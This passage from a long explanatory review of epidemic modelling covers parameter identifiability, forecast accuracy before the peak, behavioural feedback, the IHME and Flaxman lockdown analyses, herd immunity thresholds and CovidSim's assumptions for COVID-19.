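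In that example the wrong answer is easy to reject, because it requires more than twice as many susceptible people as the whole population. The reverse mistake is harder to catch, because if the latent period is the longer one, the swapped solution requires only a third as many susceptible people, which could look like existing immunity. Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen rewrote the model in terms of the sum and product of the two rates, which the data do determine, and the program then consistently found the correct values. Deciding which rate is which still requires outside information.

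Their result on unrecorded infections is more encouraging. If the recorded share is constant but unknown, the transmission rate and starting conditions cannot be recovered, but the effective reproduction number R is still identifiable. This requires data from the period when the curve bends. While growth is still exponential, their formula for R reduces to the SEIR relation given earlier, which requires knowing the latent and infectious periods.

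In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) measured how much data modellers need in practice to estimate parameters. They simulated epidemics with known parameters, added noise and fitted the same model to the first part of each curve, repeating this 500 times for each setting. They measured uncertainty as the base-10 logarithm of the upper end of a parameter's 95% interval divided by the lower end, so a value of 1 means a tenfold range. In the SEIR model, when they estimated only the transmission rate and fixed the other parameters at their true values, 30 or fewer successive counts were enough to bring the range below tenfold. When they estimated the transmission, latency and recovery rates together, they typically needed 30 to 70 counts.

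Narrow intervals were not always reliable. With the longest data series, 104 of 135 combinations of model, parameter and noise had intervals whose upper end was less than 1.26 times the lower. In 27 of those 104, fewer than 90% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value, even though the fitted model was the one that had generated the data. Parameters can be harder to estimate from real data. When Karami and colleagues fitted an SEIR model with unreported infections to San Francisco's 1918 influenza epidemic, using their noisier error model, the interval for the recovery rate still extended to zero with all 63 days of data.

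Some studies reach more optimistic conclusions. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* tests several growth curves and an SEIR model on mpox, COVID-19 and Ebola data and finds all of them practically identifiable. But it uses a generous definition, in which a parameter counts as weakly identifiable if its average error is up to 10 times the measurement error. With 20% noise in the data, estimates could be off by 200% on average and still pass. According to *On Parameter Identifiability in Network-Based Epidemic Models*, Roosa and Chowell found that R0 stayed identifiable as they made their models more complicated, though its uncertainty grew.

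### What modellers could learn before the peak

Platt, Parida and Zalloua (2021), in *Lies, Gosh Darn Lies, and not enough good statistics*, counted the unknowns in a more realistic COVID-19 model, with separate groups for exposed, asymptomatic, symptomatic and soon-to-be-hospitalised people. Nine coefficients control its early growth. After a short settling-in period, all four groups grow at the same rate and stay in fixed proportion. The growth rate gives one equation and the proportions give three, which leaves five coefficients undetermined. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes all four groups can be counted, and if only the growth rate is known, eight coefficients remain undetermined.

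The growth rate was uncertain in New York State, where testing expanded rapidly in March 2020. Platt and colleagues fitted the cumulative number of positive tests from late March and estimated a doubling time of 5.9 days. They estimated 14.7 days when they used the share of tests that were positive, to allow for the expansion in testing. Changes in testing distort both estimates. More testing inflates the cumulative count, while extending tests to people less likely to be infected lowers the positive share and makes the epidemic look slower.

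The estimate of 5.9 days also had a margin of only 0.1 days, which is surely too small. Each cumulative count includes the errors from all earlier days, so the points form a much smoother curve than independent measurements would. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, had warned during the West African Ebola epidemic that widely used fitting practices could produce large errors and far too much confidence.

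Daunizeau, Moran and colleagues (2020), in *On the reliability of model-based predictions*, tested how much forecast accuracy depends on whether the peak has passed. They simulated 1,000 epidemics by varying parameter values around a fit to French data, cut each one off at day 100 and refitted the same model, which has 21 unknown parameters. The fits explained 99% of the variation in the first 100 days on average, but the forecasts for the next 200 days were poor. Typical errors were about 20 days in the date of the peak, 10,000 in total deaths and 10 million in the number of people initially susceptible. All three errors were clearly larger when deaths had not yet peaked by day 100. Because the same model had generated the data and fitted them almost perfectly, they attribute the errors to non-identifiability, meaning that different parameter values can fit the same data about equally well.

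In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a model of the Spanish lockdown to daily data up to 29 March 2020. In the model, susceptible people enter confinement at rate q and leave it at rate p, so in the long run a share p/(p + q) of them remains exposed. The epidemic shrinks only if R0 × p/(p + q) is below 1. Growth slows after the lockdown starts whether or not this condition is met, because people are moving into confinement, so slower growth does not show that the measures are sufficient.

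The model matched the past well, but its 95% range for the future included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. Castro and colleagues put the probability that the existing measures would produce a peak at 26%. Active cases did peak around 18 April, but the government had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, so the peak doesn't show that the 26% estimate was wrong.

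The fitted values are strange. The median transmission and removal rates, 0.425 and 0.021 per day, imply an R0 of about 20 and an average infectious period of 48 days. The removal rate probably reflects how long patients stayed on the official list of active cases more than how long they could infect others. Castro and colleagues accept that such values are "effective" ones, which include the effects of whatever the model leaves out. They can be useful for extending a curve a few days ahead, but other modellers should not treat them as properties of the virus.

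To see whether better data would have helped, Castro and colleagues generated a noise-free series from the median values, which describe an epidemic that keeps growing, and fitted the model to it. The predicted numbers still varied widely, which supports their conclusion that precise forecasts before the peak are impossible. However, the fit gave only a 3% chance that the epidemic was under control, so it got the most important question right. Noise-free data would therefore have been useful, even though they would not have given Spain a date for the peak.

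Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, simulated an SIR epidemic with 1,000 tests a day and tracked how much the results raised the probability assigned to each quantity's true value. The growth rate became clear first. By the time the epidemic peaked, the data had raised the probabilities of the true growth rate, peak date and peak height to more than 20 times their initial values, on average. R0 and the total number of people infected remained poorly determined, and the recovery rate became clearer only as infections declined, since the speed of the decline depends on it.

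Case and colleagues learned almost nothing more about β or R0 when they increased the number of observations from 10 to 40 but kept them all before the peak. Milder outbreaks were also harder to learn from, which is a problem for governments because successful control measures make an outbreak milder. Their result about the peak date contradicts Castro and colleagues less than it seems to, because it describes what an analyst knows once the peak has arrived, in a model where nobody changes their behaviour.

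### Fixing values and using priors

The usual remedy is to fix some parameters at values from other studies and estimate the rest. In the SIR example, suppose an analyst knows that r lies between 0.22 and 0.24 and fixes the infectious period at 10 days. The estimate of R0 is then between 3.2 and 3.4, which looks very precise. But if the true infectious period is five days, R0 is about 2.15, well below that range. More early data would narrow the range around the wrong value. Karami and colleagues quickly succeeded in estimating the transmission rate, but theirs is a best case because they fixed the other parameters at their true values.

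Using an informative prior is more honest because it lets the analyst state a range. If the growth rate r is 0.23 per day, a prior of 5 to 10 days for the infectious period gives an R0 of 2.15 to 3.3. Nearly all of that range comes from the prior, and it will stay about as wide until the epidemic's growth slows. Readers can see this only if the modeller publishes the prior and the posterior side by side.

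Priors can still correct a very poor fit. In the Wuhan analysis, the researchers added a prior for the latent period based on infections among travellers from the city, and the estimates became plausible. They then estimated that transmission fell by about 71% around 22 January, when masks became compulsory and restrictions tightened. The 99% Bayesian interval ran from 38% to 76%, and the alternative method gave a much wider one. With an R0 of 2.5, the epidemic would have kept growing after a 38% reduction but shrunk quickly after a 76% reduction.

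A better fitting algorithm cannot replace outside information. *A comparative study of simulation-based inference methods for epidemic models* (Jang, Candan and Chowell, 2026) compared four fitting methods, three of which train neural networks on simulated epidemics to estimate a range of parameter values directly from a series of counts. With 100,000 simulations, the best of these gave results close to those of a conventional Bayesian calculation for an SEIR model with known starting conditions. When the starting conditions were unknown, many combinations of transmission rate and population size fitted equally well, and the data moved the estimates much less from their priors, whichever method was used.

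### Adding deaths and antibody surveys

Adding another kind of data can help distinguish parameters that case counts alone cannot. In the Ebola model that Jang and colleagues studied, six rates for transmission, recovery and death are structurally non-identifiable from new infections and hospital admissions, but adding deaths makes every parameter identifiable. That result assumes perfect data. When the delay between cases and deaths is stable, early deaths grow at the same rate as cases, so the death curve adds little information beyond its height.

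Estimating ascertainment, the share of infections recorded, from the height of the death curve requires knowing the IFR and the delay from infection to death. At a growth rate of 0.23 per day, an analyst who assumes a delay of 20 days when it is really 23, and an IFR of 1% when it is really 0.5%, will estimate a quarter of the true number of current infections and therefore four times the true ascertainment.

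Daunizeau and colleagues measured how much their estimates improved when they added intensive care occupancy, negative tests and recoveries to their simulated cases and deaths. Before the peak, the extra data significantly improved only the estimate of the peak's date. After the peak, the extra data improved the estimates of intensive care demand and of the number of people initially susceptible.

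With real French data up to 19 April 2020, the choice of data changed the predicted number of hospital deaths in the first wave by much more than the stated uncertainty. Using only deaths and positive tests, the model predicted 13,450 deaths, plus or minus 124. With intensive care data and negative tests included, it predicted 15,799, plus or minus 255. The model matched the recorded deaths almost equally well both times, but with the smaller dataset it substantially overestimated intensive care occupancy. The stated margin roughly doubled with the extra data, which suggests that the first margin was too narrow.

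Antibody surveys do not require an assumed IFR, and in principle they can help separate β from γ. During exponential growth, the number of people infected so far is β/r times the number currently infectious. This ratio is 1.4 in epidemic A and 1.9 in epidemic B, so an analyst with both a random swab survey and an antibody survey could tell the two epidemics apart.

In the first weeks, too few people have been infected for an antibody survey to calibrate a model reliably. If 0.1% of people are infectious, the survey has to distinguish 0.14% from 0.19%, and false positives alone can exceed either figure. Antibodies also take time to appear. If a test detects them 14 days after infection and infections double every three days, it finds only 4% of infections so far. Correcting for an unrepresentative sample adds uncertainty. Daunizeau and colleagues cite an early survey of 3,330 people in Santa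 Clara, California, where 1.5% tested positive and the adjusted estimates for the whole population ran from 2.4% to 4.3%. A modeller who calibrated to the adjusted figures would start with up to nearly three times as many past infections as one using the raw result.

Platt and colleagues propose recruiting a random sample of people in several regions and recording when each person is infected, becomes infectious, falls ill, is hospitalised and recovers. Such a study would measure the latent and infectious periods directly, so modellers would not have to infer them from the epidemic curve. It would have to start before an outbreak or very early in one, and it would need a large sample because infections are still rare then.

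## Which influences on transmission a model includes

Even if a modeller knows the latent period, the infectious period and the fatality ratio exactly, the model still needs a rule for how transmission changes over time. The basic SEIR model has a constant transmission rate, β. Using it means assuming that people go on meeting as usual while deaths mount, that governments do nothing, and that the virus spreads as easily in July as in January. Leaving out any influence means assuming that it stays constant. According to *Accurate long-range forecasting of COVID-19 mortality in the USA*, this assumption is roughly valid for a forecast one week ahead but not for four weeks or more.

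### How influences enter the equations

A common approach multiplies the starting transmission rate, β₀, by a factor for each influence:

$$\beta(t) = \beta_0 \times m_{policy}(t) \times m_{behaviour}(t) \times w(t)$$

The factors represent official measures, people's own caution and the season, and a factor of 1 leaves transmission unchanged. In *SL-BiLEM*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) write the policy factor as 1 − ρs, where s is the strictness of the rules, from 0 to 1, and ρ is the largest proportional reduction in transmission that rules can achieve. If ρ is 0.7, rules of half the maximum strictness cut transmission by 35%. Without this factor, a model calibrated before a lockdown overestimates growth once the lockdown begins. A model calibrated during a lockdown projects a decline that may end when restrictions are lifted.

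A model that multiplies the effects of rules and voluntary caution also assumes that the two act independently. If each alone would halve transmission, multiplying them leaves a quarter of it. But if the people who obey the rules are the ones who would have stayed at home anyway, half remains.

For the season, modellers often use a wave that repeats each year:

$$w(t) = 1 + a\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(t-t_{peak})}{365}\right)$$

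If the seasonal amplitude a is 0.2, an epidemic whose reproduction number averages 1.0 over the year has an R of 1.2 in midwinter and 0.8 in midsummer. A model fitted to summer data without a seasonal term will miss the autumn rise. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* found that leading models made largely similar forecasts for summer 2020 but diverged over the following autumn and winter, probably because they assumed different seasonal effects.

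Waning immunity adds a flow of ωR people a day from the recovered group back to the susceptible one, where 1/ω is the average duration of immunity. In an SIR model with an R0 of 3, a five-day infectious period and immunity lasting a year on average, new infections eventually settle at about 0.18% of the population a day, or two-thirds of the population a year, whereas without waning the epidemic dies out. The two models give almost the same curve in the first weeks, when few people have recovered, so a modeller cannot tell from early data that the flow is missing.

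A new variant needs its own infectious group, I_v:

$$\frac{dI_v}{dt} = \beta_v\frac{(S+\varepsilon R)}{N}I_v - \gamma I_v$$

Suppose restrictions hold the old strain at an R of 0.8, and a variant that spreads 50% more easily, with an R of 1.2, causes 1% of new infections. If each generation takes five days, total new infections fall for about 60 days and then rise, although nobody has changed their behaviour. A model with a single strain would project a continued decline.

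*Is It Possible to Predict COVID-19?* points out that an SIR model with constant parameters, which omits all of these influences, can never explain repeated waves.

### When people react to deaths

People's caution differs from the season because it depends on the epidemic itself. Suppose R0 is 3, each infected person infects others five days later, and 1% of infected people die. Let transmission fall as f, the number of deaths per million people per day, rises:

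$$R = \frac{R_0\,S/N}{1+f/5}$$

People halve transmission when deaths reach 5 per million a day and cut it by two-thirds when deaths reach 10. Infections stop growing when R equals 1, which happens at

$$f = 5\left(R_0\frac{S}{N}-1\right)$$

While nearly everyone is still susceptible, deaths tend to return to 10 per million a day. If deaths go higher, R drops below 1 and deaths fall. If deaths go lower, people relax and deaths rise again.

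The table shows new infections per million people per day for this example, in five-day steps. Anyone exposed more than once counts as a single infection.

| Day | Nobody reacts | People react at once | People react 20 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 180 | 155 | 180 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 620 | 1,570 |
| 30 | 13,100 | 920 | 11,100 |
| 40 | 56,400 | 960 | 22,800 |
| 50 | 21,200 | 960 | 2,100 |
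| 60 | 920 | 940 | 7 |

When nobody reacts, infections rise to one tall peak and about 94% of people catch the virus. When people react immediately, infections level off at less than a fiftieth of that peak, then decline slowly as fewer people remain susceptible. After 150 days, about 820 people per million are still being infected each day, and 12% of people have been infected.

The last column is harder to reconcile with the theory. Deaths occur about three weeks after infection, so in a fast-growing epidemic, people who react to deaths react too late to prevent a high peak. Infections then collapse, people relax, and a second wave follows months later. For infections to plateau, people must respond to an earlier signal, such as case counts or news from abroad. People did respond to such signals in March 2020. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19* (Chin, Ioannidis and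 colleagues, 2020) examined 14 European countries and found that in most of them, movement recorded by mobile phones began to fall before the first lockdown.

### Whether feedback improves forecasts

In *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022) began by comparing 490,210 forecasts of American COVID-19 deaths, which 61 models had made between April 2020 and March 2021 for up to 20 weeks ahead. Purely statistical models did better than most compartmental models up to four or five weeks ahead, but worse beyond that. On average, the best forecasts came from compartmental models whose makers reset the numbers of exposed and infectious people to match recent data before projecting forward.

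These are only associations, since teams that reset their models may have been more skilled in other ways. Rahmandad and colleagues therefore built a small model of their own, SEIRb, and removed one feature at a time. Its transmission rate is

$$\beta = \frac{\beta_0\,w}{(1+\alpha f')^{\gamma}}$$

where w is the effect of the weather and f′ is the recent death rate as people perceive it, which lags behind the real one. Two constants, α and γ, set the strength of the response (γ is not the recovery rate here). People can become cautious at one speed and relax at another. For each of 46 dates, they calibrated the model to data up to the previous day and projected deaths in 53 states and territories.

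SEIRb with the feedback beat the median forecast of all the models, which is hard to do. Without the feedback, it did worse than the median and most individual models. Resetting helped for up to about eight weeks, and the weather mattered more at longer range.

This is good evidence that feedback helps, but the size of the gain is less certain. The version without feedback was a weak baseline because only the weather could change its transmission rate. Rahmandad and colleagues also designed SEIRb after seeing that American deaths had come in waves, and they acknowledge that hindsight may have helped. Epidemics in neighbouring states rose and fell together, so the thousands of comparisons are far from independent. The test also ended before the Delta variant arrived.

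Feedback also explains why a forecast that deaths would stay at their latest level beat many of the 61 models. If caution keeps bringing R back towards 1, "no change" is a sensible guess. Models in which growth continues tend to project too many deaths, and *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* found this tendency in several transmission models, including one from Imperial College London, even within the first four weeks. Yet *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19* found only one model used to forecast deaths that explicitly assumed policy would change as the pandemic got worse.

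More recent work uses reported cases instead of deaths as the signal. In *Risk-mediated transmission dynamics govern epidemic trajectories beyond physical mobility*, Omori, Ito and colleagues (2026) assume that caution grows with the logarithm of cases, so a rise from 10 to 100 cases increases caution as much as a rise from 100 to 1,000. Their model also lets people tire of precautions. They fitted it to cases from seven places, including England, Tokyo and Florida, between March and late 2020. In all seven, it fitted better than either a model driven by policy and season or one driven by phone-based movement data, even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

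Movement had returned towards normal by late 2020, but the estimated effect of caution stayed strong. Omori and colleagues attribute this to masks, ventilation and distancing, which phones do not record. Their explanation is plausible, but they estimated the effect of caution by adjusting it until the model matched the cases, and they assumed that surveillance recorded a constant share of infections throughout 2020. They also tested how well the model fits past data, which is easier than forecasting.

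### The early IHME model

The best-known American model of spring 2020 left out transmission altogether. In late March, IHME, the research institute introduced earlier, began publishing projections for every state, and White House briefings soon cited them. Its modellers fitted an S-shaped curve to cumulative deaths per head:

$$D(t) = \frac{p}{2}\left[1+\operatorname{erf}\big(a(t-b)\big)\right]$$

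Here p is the final death toll, b is the date of the peak, a sets the steepness, and erf is the error function, which rises from −1 to 1. The modellers accounted for distancing through the date of the peak, which they estimated partly from the timing of Wuhan's lockdown and the decline that followed. They assumed that states without strict measures would adopt them within a week and that every state would keep them until the end of May.

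The slope of this curve gives daily deaths, and it is a symmetrical bell:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \frac{p\,a}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,e^{-a^2(t-b)^2}$$

Daily deaths therefore fall as fast as they rose, and by a larger percentage each day. If they climb from 100 to 1,000 in the 15 days before the peak, the curve has them back at 100 after another 15 days and at about 0.1 after 30. But if R settles a little below 1 and deaths halve every three weeks, about 370 people a day would still be dying 30 days after the peak. No choice of p, a and b can produce such a slow decline after that rise.

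IHME's first release projected about 81,000 American deaths over four months, with a range of 38,000 to 162,000. In early April, IHME lowered its estimate to about 60,000 deaths by 4 August. The United States passed 60,000 before the end of April and had recorded more than 150,000 by early August, within the first range but far above both central estimates.

The daily ranges were much too narrow. When statisticians compared the early projections for each state with the deaths reported the next day, as many as 70% of the reported counts fell outside the stated 95% range. Some of these misses occurred because states often published weekend deaths late, but a range for reported deaths has to allow for irregular reporting. The ranges also shrank as the projected curve approached zero, so they were narrowest for the summer, even though the March data held the least information about that period.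 They included uncertainty about the curve's three parameters but not the possibility that deaths would not follow such a curve.

On 4 May IHME added a transmission model, and its projected death toll for early August jumped to about 134,000. Later versions also included policy feedback, and in the scenario IHME called most likely, states reimposed restrictions when projected deaths passed 8 per million a day, according to Rahmandad and colleagues.

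The redesign seems to have worked. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* found that, among models released in July 2020, IHME's had a typical error of 23.7% at 12 weeks ahead and Imperial's had 98.8%. IHME researchers wrote that comparison, but Rahmandad and colleagues, who had no stake in IHME's model, also ranked it among the best at long range. The forecasts they scored were still labeled "IHME-CurveFit".

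### How much lockdowns reduced transmission

The same omissions matter when researchers use a model to explain the past. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, estimated how much official measures had reduced transmission in 11 countries by 4 May 2020. They worked backwards from deaths to infections, using a fixed fatality ratio and fixed delays, and allowed R to change only on days when a government introduced a measure:

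$$R_t = R_0\exp\left(-\sum_k \alpha_k I_k(t)\right)$$

I_k is 1 while measure k is in force and 0 otherwise, and α_k is the strength of its effect. The five measures were advice on distancing, self-isolation of the ill, school closures, bans on public events, and lockdown. In the model, each had the same effect everywhere, except that the last measure in each country had an extra effect of its own.

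Flaxman and colleagues estimated that lockdown cut transmission by 81% (95% interval 75 to 87%). That alone would bring an R0 of 3.8 down to about 0.7. They said the other measures had come too close together for the model to separate their effects. They estimated that all the measures together had prevented 3.1 million deaths. According to *The coronavirus response*, the Belgian state used the paper in legal proceedings to defend its policy, which it said had saved 120,000 lives in Belgium.

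The estimate of 3.1 million deaths prevented comes from comparing the fitted model with one in which R stays at its initial value until May. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledge that R would have fallen somewhat without any government action, so the comparison overstates the number of deaths prevented. They add that overwhelmed hospitals would have increased deaths without intervention, which has the opposite effect on the estimate. The worked example above suggests that the overstatement could be very large, because voluntary caution alone can turn a tall peak into a plateau.

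The results for Sweden cast doubt on the 81% estimate. Sweden never had a lockdown, yet transmission there fell too. Researchers who re-ran the published code found that the model estimated a 71% reduction from Sweden's ban on public events, but less than 2% from the same ban in the other ten countries. This was possible because the model included an extra effect for the last measure. Which Swedish measure came last depended on definitions, such as whether a ban on gatherings of more than 500 people counted or only the later ban on more than 50. When the researchers changed these definitions, the large effect moved to whichever measure was then last. The death data showed that transmission had fallen sharply, but the measure to which the model attributed the fall depended on the model's structure.

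Chin and colleagues compared the Flaxman model with a second Imperial College model, in which R follows movement data and can drift from week to week. Both reproduced daily deaths about equally well to the eye. They disagreed about when transmission had fallen:

| Country | R just before lockdown, stepwise model | R just after lockdown, stepwise model | R at lockdown, movement model |
|---|---|---|---|
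| United Kingdom | 3.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Denmark | 3.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Germany | 3.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Italy | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Spain | 4.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Belgium | 4.3 | 0.9 | 4.8 |

In the movement model, R was already below 1 in four of the ten countries when lockdown began. This model scored better on three statistical measures that weigh fit against complexity. Chin and colleagues concluded that the claimed benefits of lockdown "appear grossly exaggerated".

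That goes further than their evidence. Their third model included both movement and official measures, and with data up to 5 May its lockdown effect was not statistically significant. But the 95% interval for the coefficient ran from −0.23 to 4.25. Under the model's equation, if nothing else reduced transmission, that range covers everything from an 11% increase in transmission to a 97% cut. With data up to 12 July, the effect was significant. When Chin and colleagues published the work in 2021, they described such estimates in the title as "non-robust" and heavily dependent on the model, which fits the results better.

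*Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2020) also revised the Flaxman model, letting R vary smoothly instead of in sudden steps, and found that British infections were probably falling before the lockdown. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the question for several European countries. However, a smooth curve can spread a sudden drop in R over the days before it happened, and a stepwise curve can make a gradual change look sudden. Critics of the 2024 paper also objected that daily deaths alone cannot establish the date of the peak, and asked for supporting evidence from movement data or antibody surveys.

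Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) answered the criticism of their code in the same journal, in *Reply to: The effect of interventions on COVID-19*. Their original paper had already addressed part of it by reporting that lockdown effects stayed large in every country even when the model estimated each country's effect separately. Sharing data between countries was therefore not the main cause of the result. The timing problem remains, because R could still change only when a measure began.

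In January 2021, Seth Flaxman and his co-author Samir Bhatt commented on a different study, which had found no clear benefit from strict measures. The statistician Andrew Gelman published their remarks on his blog in *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021). Flaxman said that after so many second and third lockdowns the effects were visible to the naked eye, and complained that people were treating a lack of evidence for an effect as evidence of no effect. Bhatt conceded that it was still very difficult to separate compulsory from voluntary changes without data on compliance.

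Gelman added that the effect of a lockdown depends on the alternative it is compared with. An order to stay at home changes little if people are already doing so, but may change a great deal if they are not. In *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?*, Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2020) made a similar point mathematically, showing that such models estimate a measure's average additional effect alongside the other measures usually in force at the time.

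Differences in which measures a model includes help to explain apparently conflicting results. Flaxman and colleagues did not treat business closures as a separate measure, but a later analysis of European and other countries did. The later analysis found large effects from closing businesses and schools and from limiting gatherings to ten people, but a comparatively small additional effect from ordering people to stay at home. Where a government introduced all of these measures within days of each other, the Flaxman model would tend to attribute their combined effect to lockdown.

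Later waves made it easier to separate the effects of individual measures because governments combined them in more varied ways. *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* estimated that night-time curfews in Europe's second wave cut transmission by 13% (6 to 20%), and checked its results under 86 sets of conditions, including some that allowed for unrecorded influences. Comparing places that introduced a measure with places that had not also helps to isolate its effect. In American data, *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* found that methods without such a comparison tended to overestimate effects, because people were voluntarily changing their behaviour at the same time.

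### Unequal susceptibility and herd immunity

The basic SEIR model also assumes that everyone is equally easy to infect. Infections then start to decline once a share 1 − 1/R0 of people are immune (67% for an R0 of 3), the herd immunity threshold. But some people have far more contacts or catch the virus more easily, and they tend to be infected first. Those who remain are harder to infect, so the epidemic slows sooner than the model predicts.

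Let v be the variance of susceptibility divided by the square of its average. If susceptibility follows a gamma distribution, the average susceptibility of the people not yet infected falls in proportion to (S/N)^v. Multiplying by the share of people who remain gives

$$R = R_0\left(\frac{S}{N}\right)^{1+v}$$

Setting R to 1 gives the threshold:

$$1-\left(\frac{1}{R_0}\right)^{1/(1+v)}$$

With an R0 of 3, the herd immunity threshold is 67% if v is zero, 42% if v is 1 and 20% if v is 4. In 2020 some modellers published thresholds of 10 to 20%, which would have meant that badly hit cities were already close to herd immunity. Flaxman and colleagues gave a threshold of about 70% for an R0 of 3.8.

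The low estimates of the threshold depended on separating the effects of unequal susceptibility from those of caution, which isn't possible with early data. Suppose R falls from 3 to 1 by the time 10% of people have been infected. A 63% cut in contacts with equal susceptibility would explain this, and so would unequal susceptibility with a v of about 9.4 and no change in behaviour. If people went back to normal, R would rise to 2.7 under the first explanation but stay at 1 under the second. Only the second explanation is possible in a model without a term for caution, so the model makes the threshold look much too low.

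Later waves were strong evidence against herd immunity thresholds of 10 to 20%. In the Malian communities described earlier, the share of people with antibodies rose from 10.9% to 54.7% within months. Infections continue for a while after an epidemic reaches the threshold, but with an R0 of 3 and a v of 4, an unchecked epidemic would end after infecting about 33% of people. About 17% of London blood donors had antibodies in spring 2020, but the city had a very large wave the following winter.

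The evidence from Manaus, Brazil, is harder to interpret. Researchers estimated from blood donors that about three-quarters of the city's people had been infected by October 2020, above even the classical threshold for an R0 of 3, yet its hospitals were overwhelmed in January 2021. The estimate may have been too high, immunity may have faded, and a new variant, Gamma, was spreading. London's winter wave also involved a new variant, Alpha, which spread more easily. These waves therefore do not show that people are equally susceptible. Wood and colleagues argue that neglecting most individual variation distorted epidemic models. Their argument has merit, because some variation certainly exists and lowers the threshold. A modeller who wants to include this variation needs contact surveys or individual records, because its size is hard to estimate from total cases or deaths.

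### The cost of adding more influences

Each influence added to a model brings more parameters, and the available data may not be enough to estimate them separately. If rules and caution begin in the same week, modellers can estimate only their combined effect. A fall in R from 3 to 0.75 could come from rules that halve transmission and caution that halves it again, or from rules alone. If the rules then ended while people stayed cautious, R would rise to 1.5 in the first case and 3 in the second.

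Omori and colleagues modelled two delays, one before people react to cases and one before governments do. The delays are hard to estimate separately because both reactions follow the same case counts, so a longer value for one can make up for a shorter value for the other. Leaving out the public's reaction did not solve the problem, because the fitted policy delay then shrank to almost zero, as if governments had acted on the day cases rose. Omori and colleagues recommend using data from several waves to separate the two delays.

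Another approach restricts how an added influence can vary. Wang and colleagues use a neural network to learn how compliance responds to risk, but require compliance to rise with risk, change smoothly and avoid large daily jumps. When policy changed, their model's forecast error grew by 53%, compared with 1,142% for unconstrained neural networks. The tests used outbreaks on a cruise ship and in schools, so they are weak evidence of how the model would perform in a national epidemic. Compliance could also stop rising with risk if people grow tired of restrictions, a behaviour that Omori and colleagues added to their model.

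Including a real influence can also make a projection worse if the modeller gets its size wrong. Omori and colleagues took their seasonal effect from earlier research. In their simulations of Hong Kong and Qatar, drier winter air raised R by a factor of 1.3 and caused a steep rise in cases late in 2020, while actual cases stayed level or fell. Omori and colleagues suggest that contact tracing and quarantine, which the model lacks, kept transmission down.

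The SEIRb model has no age groups, hospitals, travel, vaccines or variants, and Rahmandad and colleagues estimated only about six main parameters for each state. Those omissions did little harm to forecasts of total deaths before April 2021, but they would make the model useless for deciding whom to vaccinate first.

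## How uncertain inputs affect the output of CovidSim

CovidSim, the agent-based model behind *Report 9*, is far more detailed than SEIRb. Its input files hold 940 numbers, too many for anyone to measure them all accurately. Outside researchers have since rerun the model thousands of times to find out which inputs affect its output and by how much.

### What went into the projections

Ferguson and colleagues adapted CovidSim from a model for planning against pandemic influenza. Its simulated people catch the virus at home, at school or work, or through random contacts in the community. With the parameter values the team chose, each of these three routes accounts for about a third of transmission.

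The team set R0 at 2.4, based on early growth in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They set the average generation interval at 6.5 days. They introduced infections from early January 2020 at a rate that doubled every five days, and adjusted that rate until simulated deaths matched the total recorded by 14 March. They assumed that 4.4% of infected people go to hospital, that 30% of those need critical care and that half of the critical patients die. Deaths among critical patients account for about three-quarters of the assumed IFR of 0.9%, and the rest occur among other hospital patients.

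The team also had to put numbers on how people would respond to each measure:

| Measure | Assumed change in contacts | Assumed compliance |
|---|---|---|
| People with symptoms isolate for 7 days | Down 75% outside the home | 70% |
| Their households quarantine for 14 days | Down 75% in the community, doubled at home | 50% |
| People over 70 keep their distance | Down 50% at work and 75% elsewhere, up 25% at home | 75% |
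| Everyone keeps their distance | Down 75% in the community and 25% at work, up 25% at home | Included in the reductions |
| Schools and most universities close | Up 25% in the community and, for students' families, 50% at home | Not applicable |

Ferguson and colleagues described these assumptions as plausible and largely pessimistic. They had little to check the assumptions against, because no country had kept up such disruptive measures for so long.

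The model projected that if nobody took any measures or changed their behaviour, 81% of people would catch the virus, 510,000 would die in Great Britain and demand for critical care would peak at more than 30 times the supply. The death toll can be approximated without a simulation, since multiplying 81% of about 65 million people by an infection fatality rate of 0.9% gives roughly 470,000.

Ferguson and colleagues then compared two strategies, mitigation and suppression. Mitigation slows the epidemic without stopping it. The best version combined isolation, household quarantine and distancing by people over 70, mostly for three months. It halved deaths to about 250,000, but critical care demand still peaked at eight times capacity. Suppression pushes R below 1 and keeps infections low. In the suppression simulations, general distancing and school closures started whenever weekly new critical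 care cases passed a trigger and stopped when they fell to a quarter of it, while isolation and household quarantine continued throughout. The table gives projected deaths in Great Britain over two years when all four measures were available.

| R0 | No measures | Four measures, trigger of 60 cases a week | Four measures, trigger of 400 cases a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 410,000 | 5,600 | 26,000 |
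| 2.2 | 460,000 | 6,900 | 31,000 |
| 2.4 | 510,000 | 8,700 | 39,000 |
| 2.6 | 550,000 | 12,000 | 48,000 |

Even within the report's own tables, the death estimates under suppression were much more sensitive to uncertain inputs than the estimate of 510,000 deaths with no action. Raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 adds about a third to deaths if nobody acts, because most people catch the virus either way. With four measures and the lower trigger, the same increase more than doubles deaths. Waiting for the higher trigger instead of the lower one multiplies deaths by four or more.

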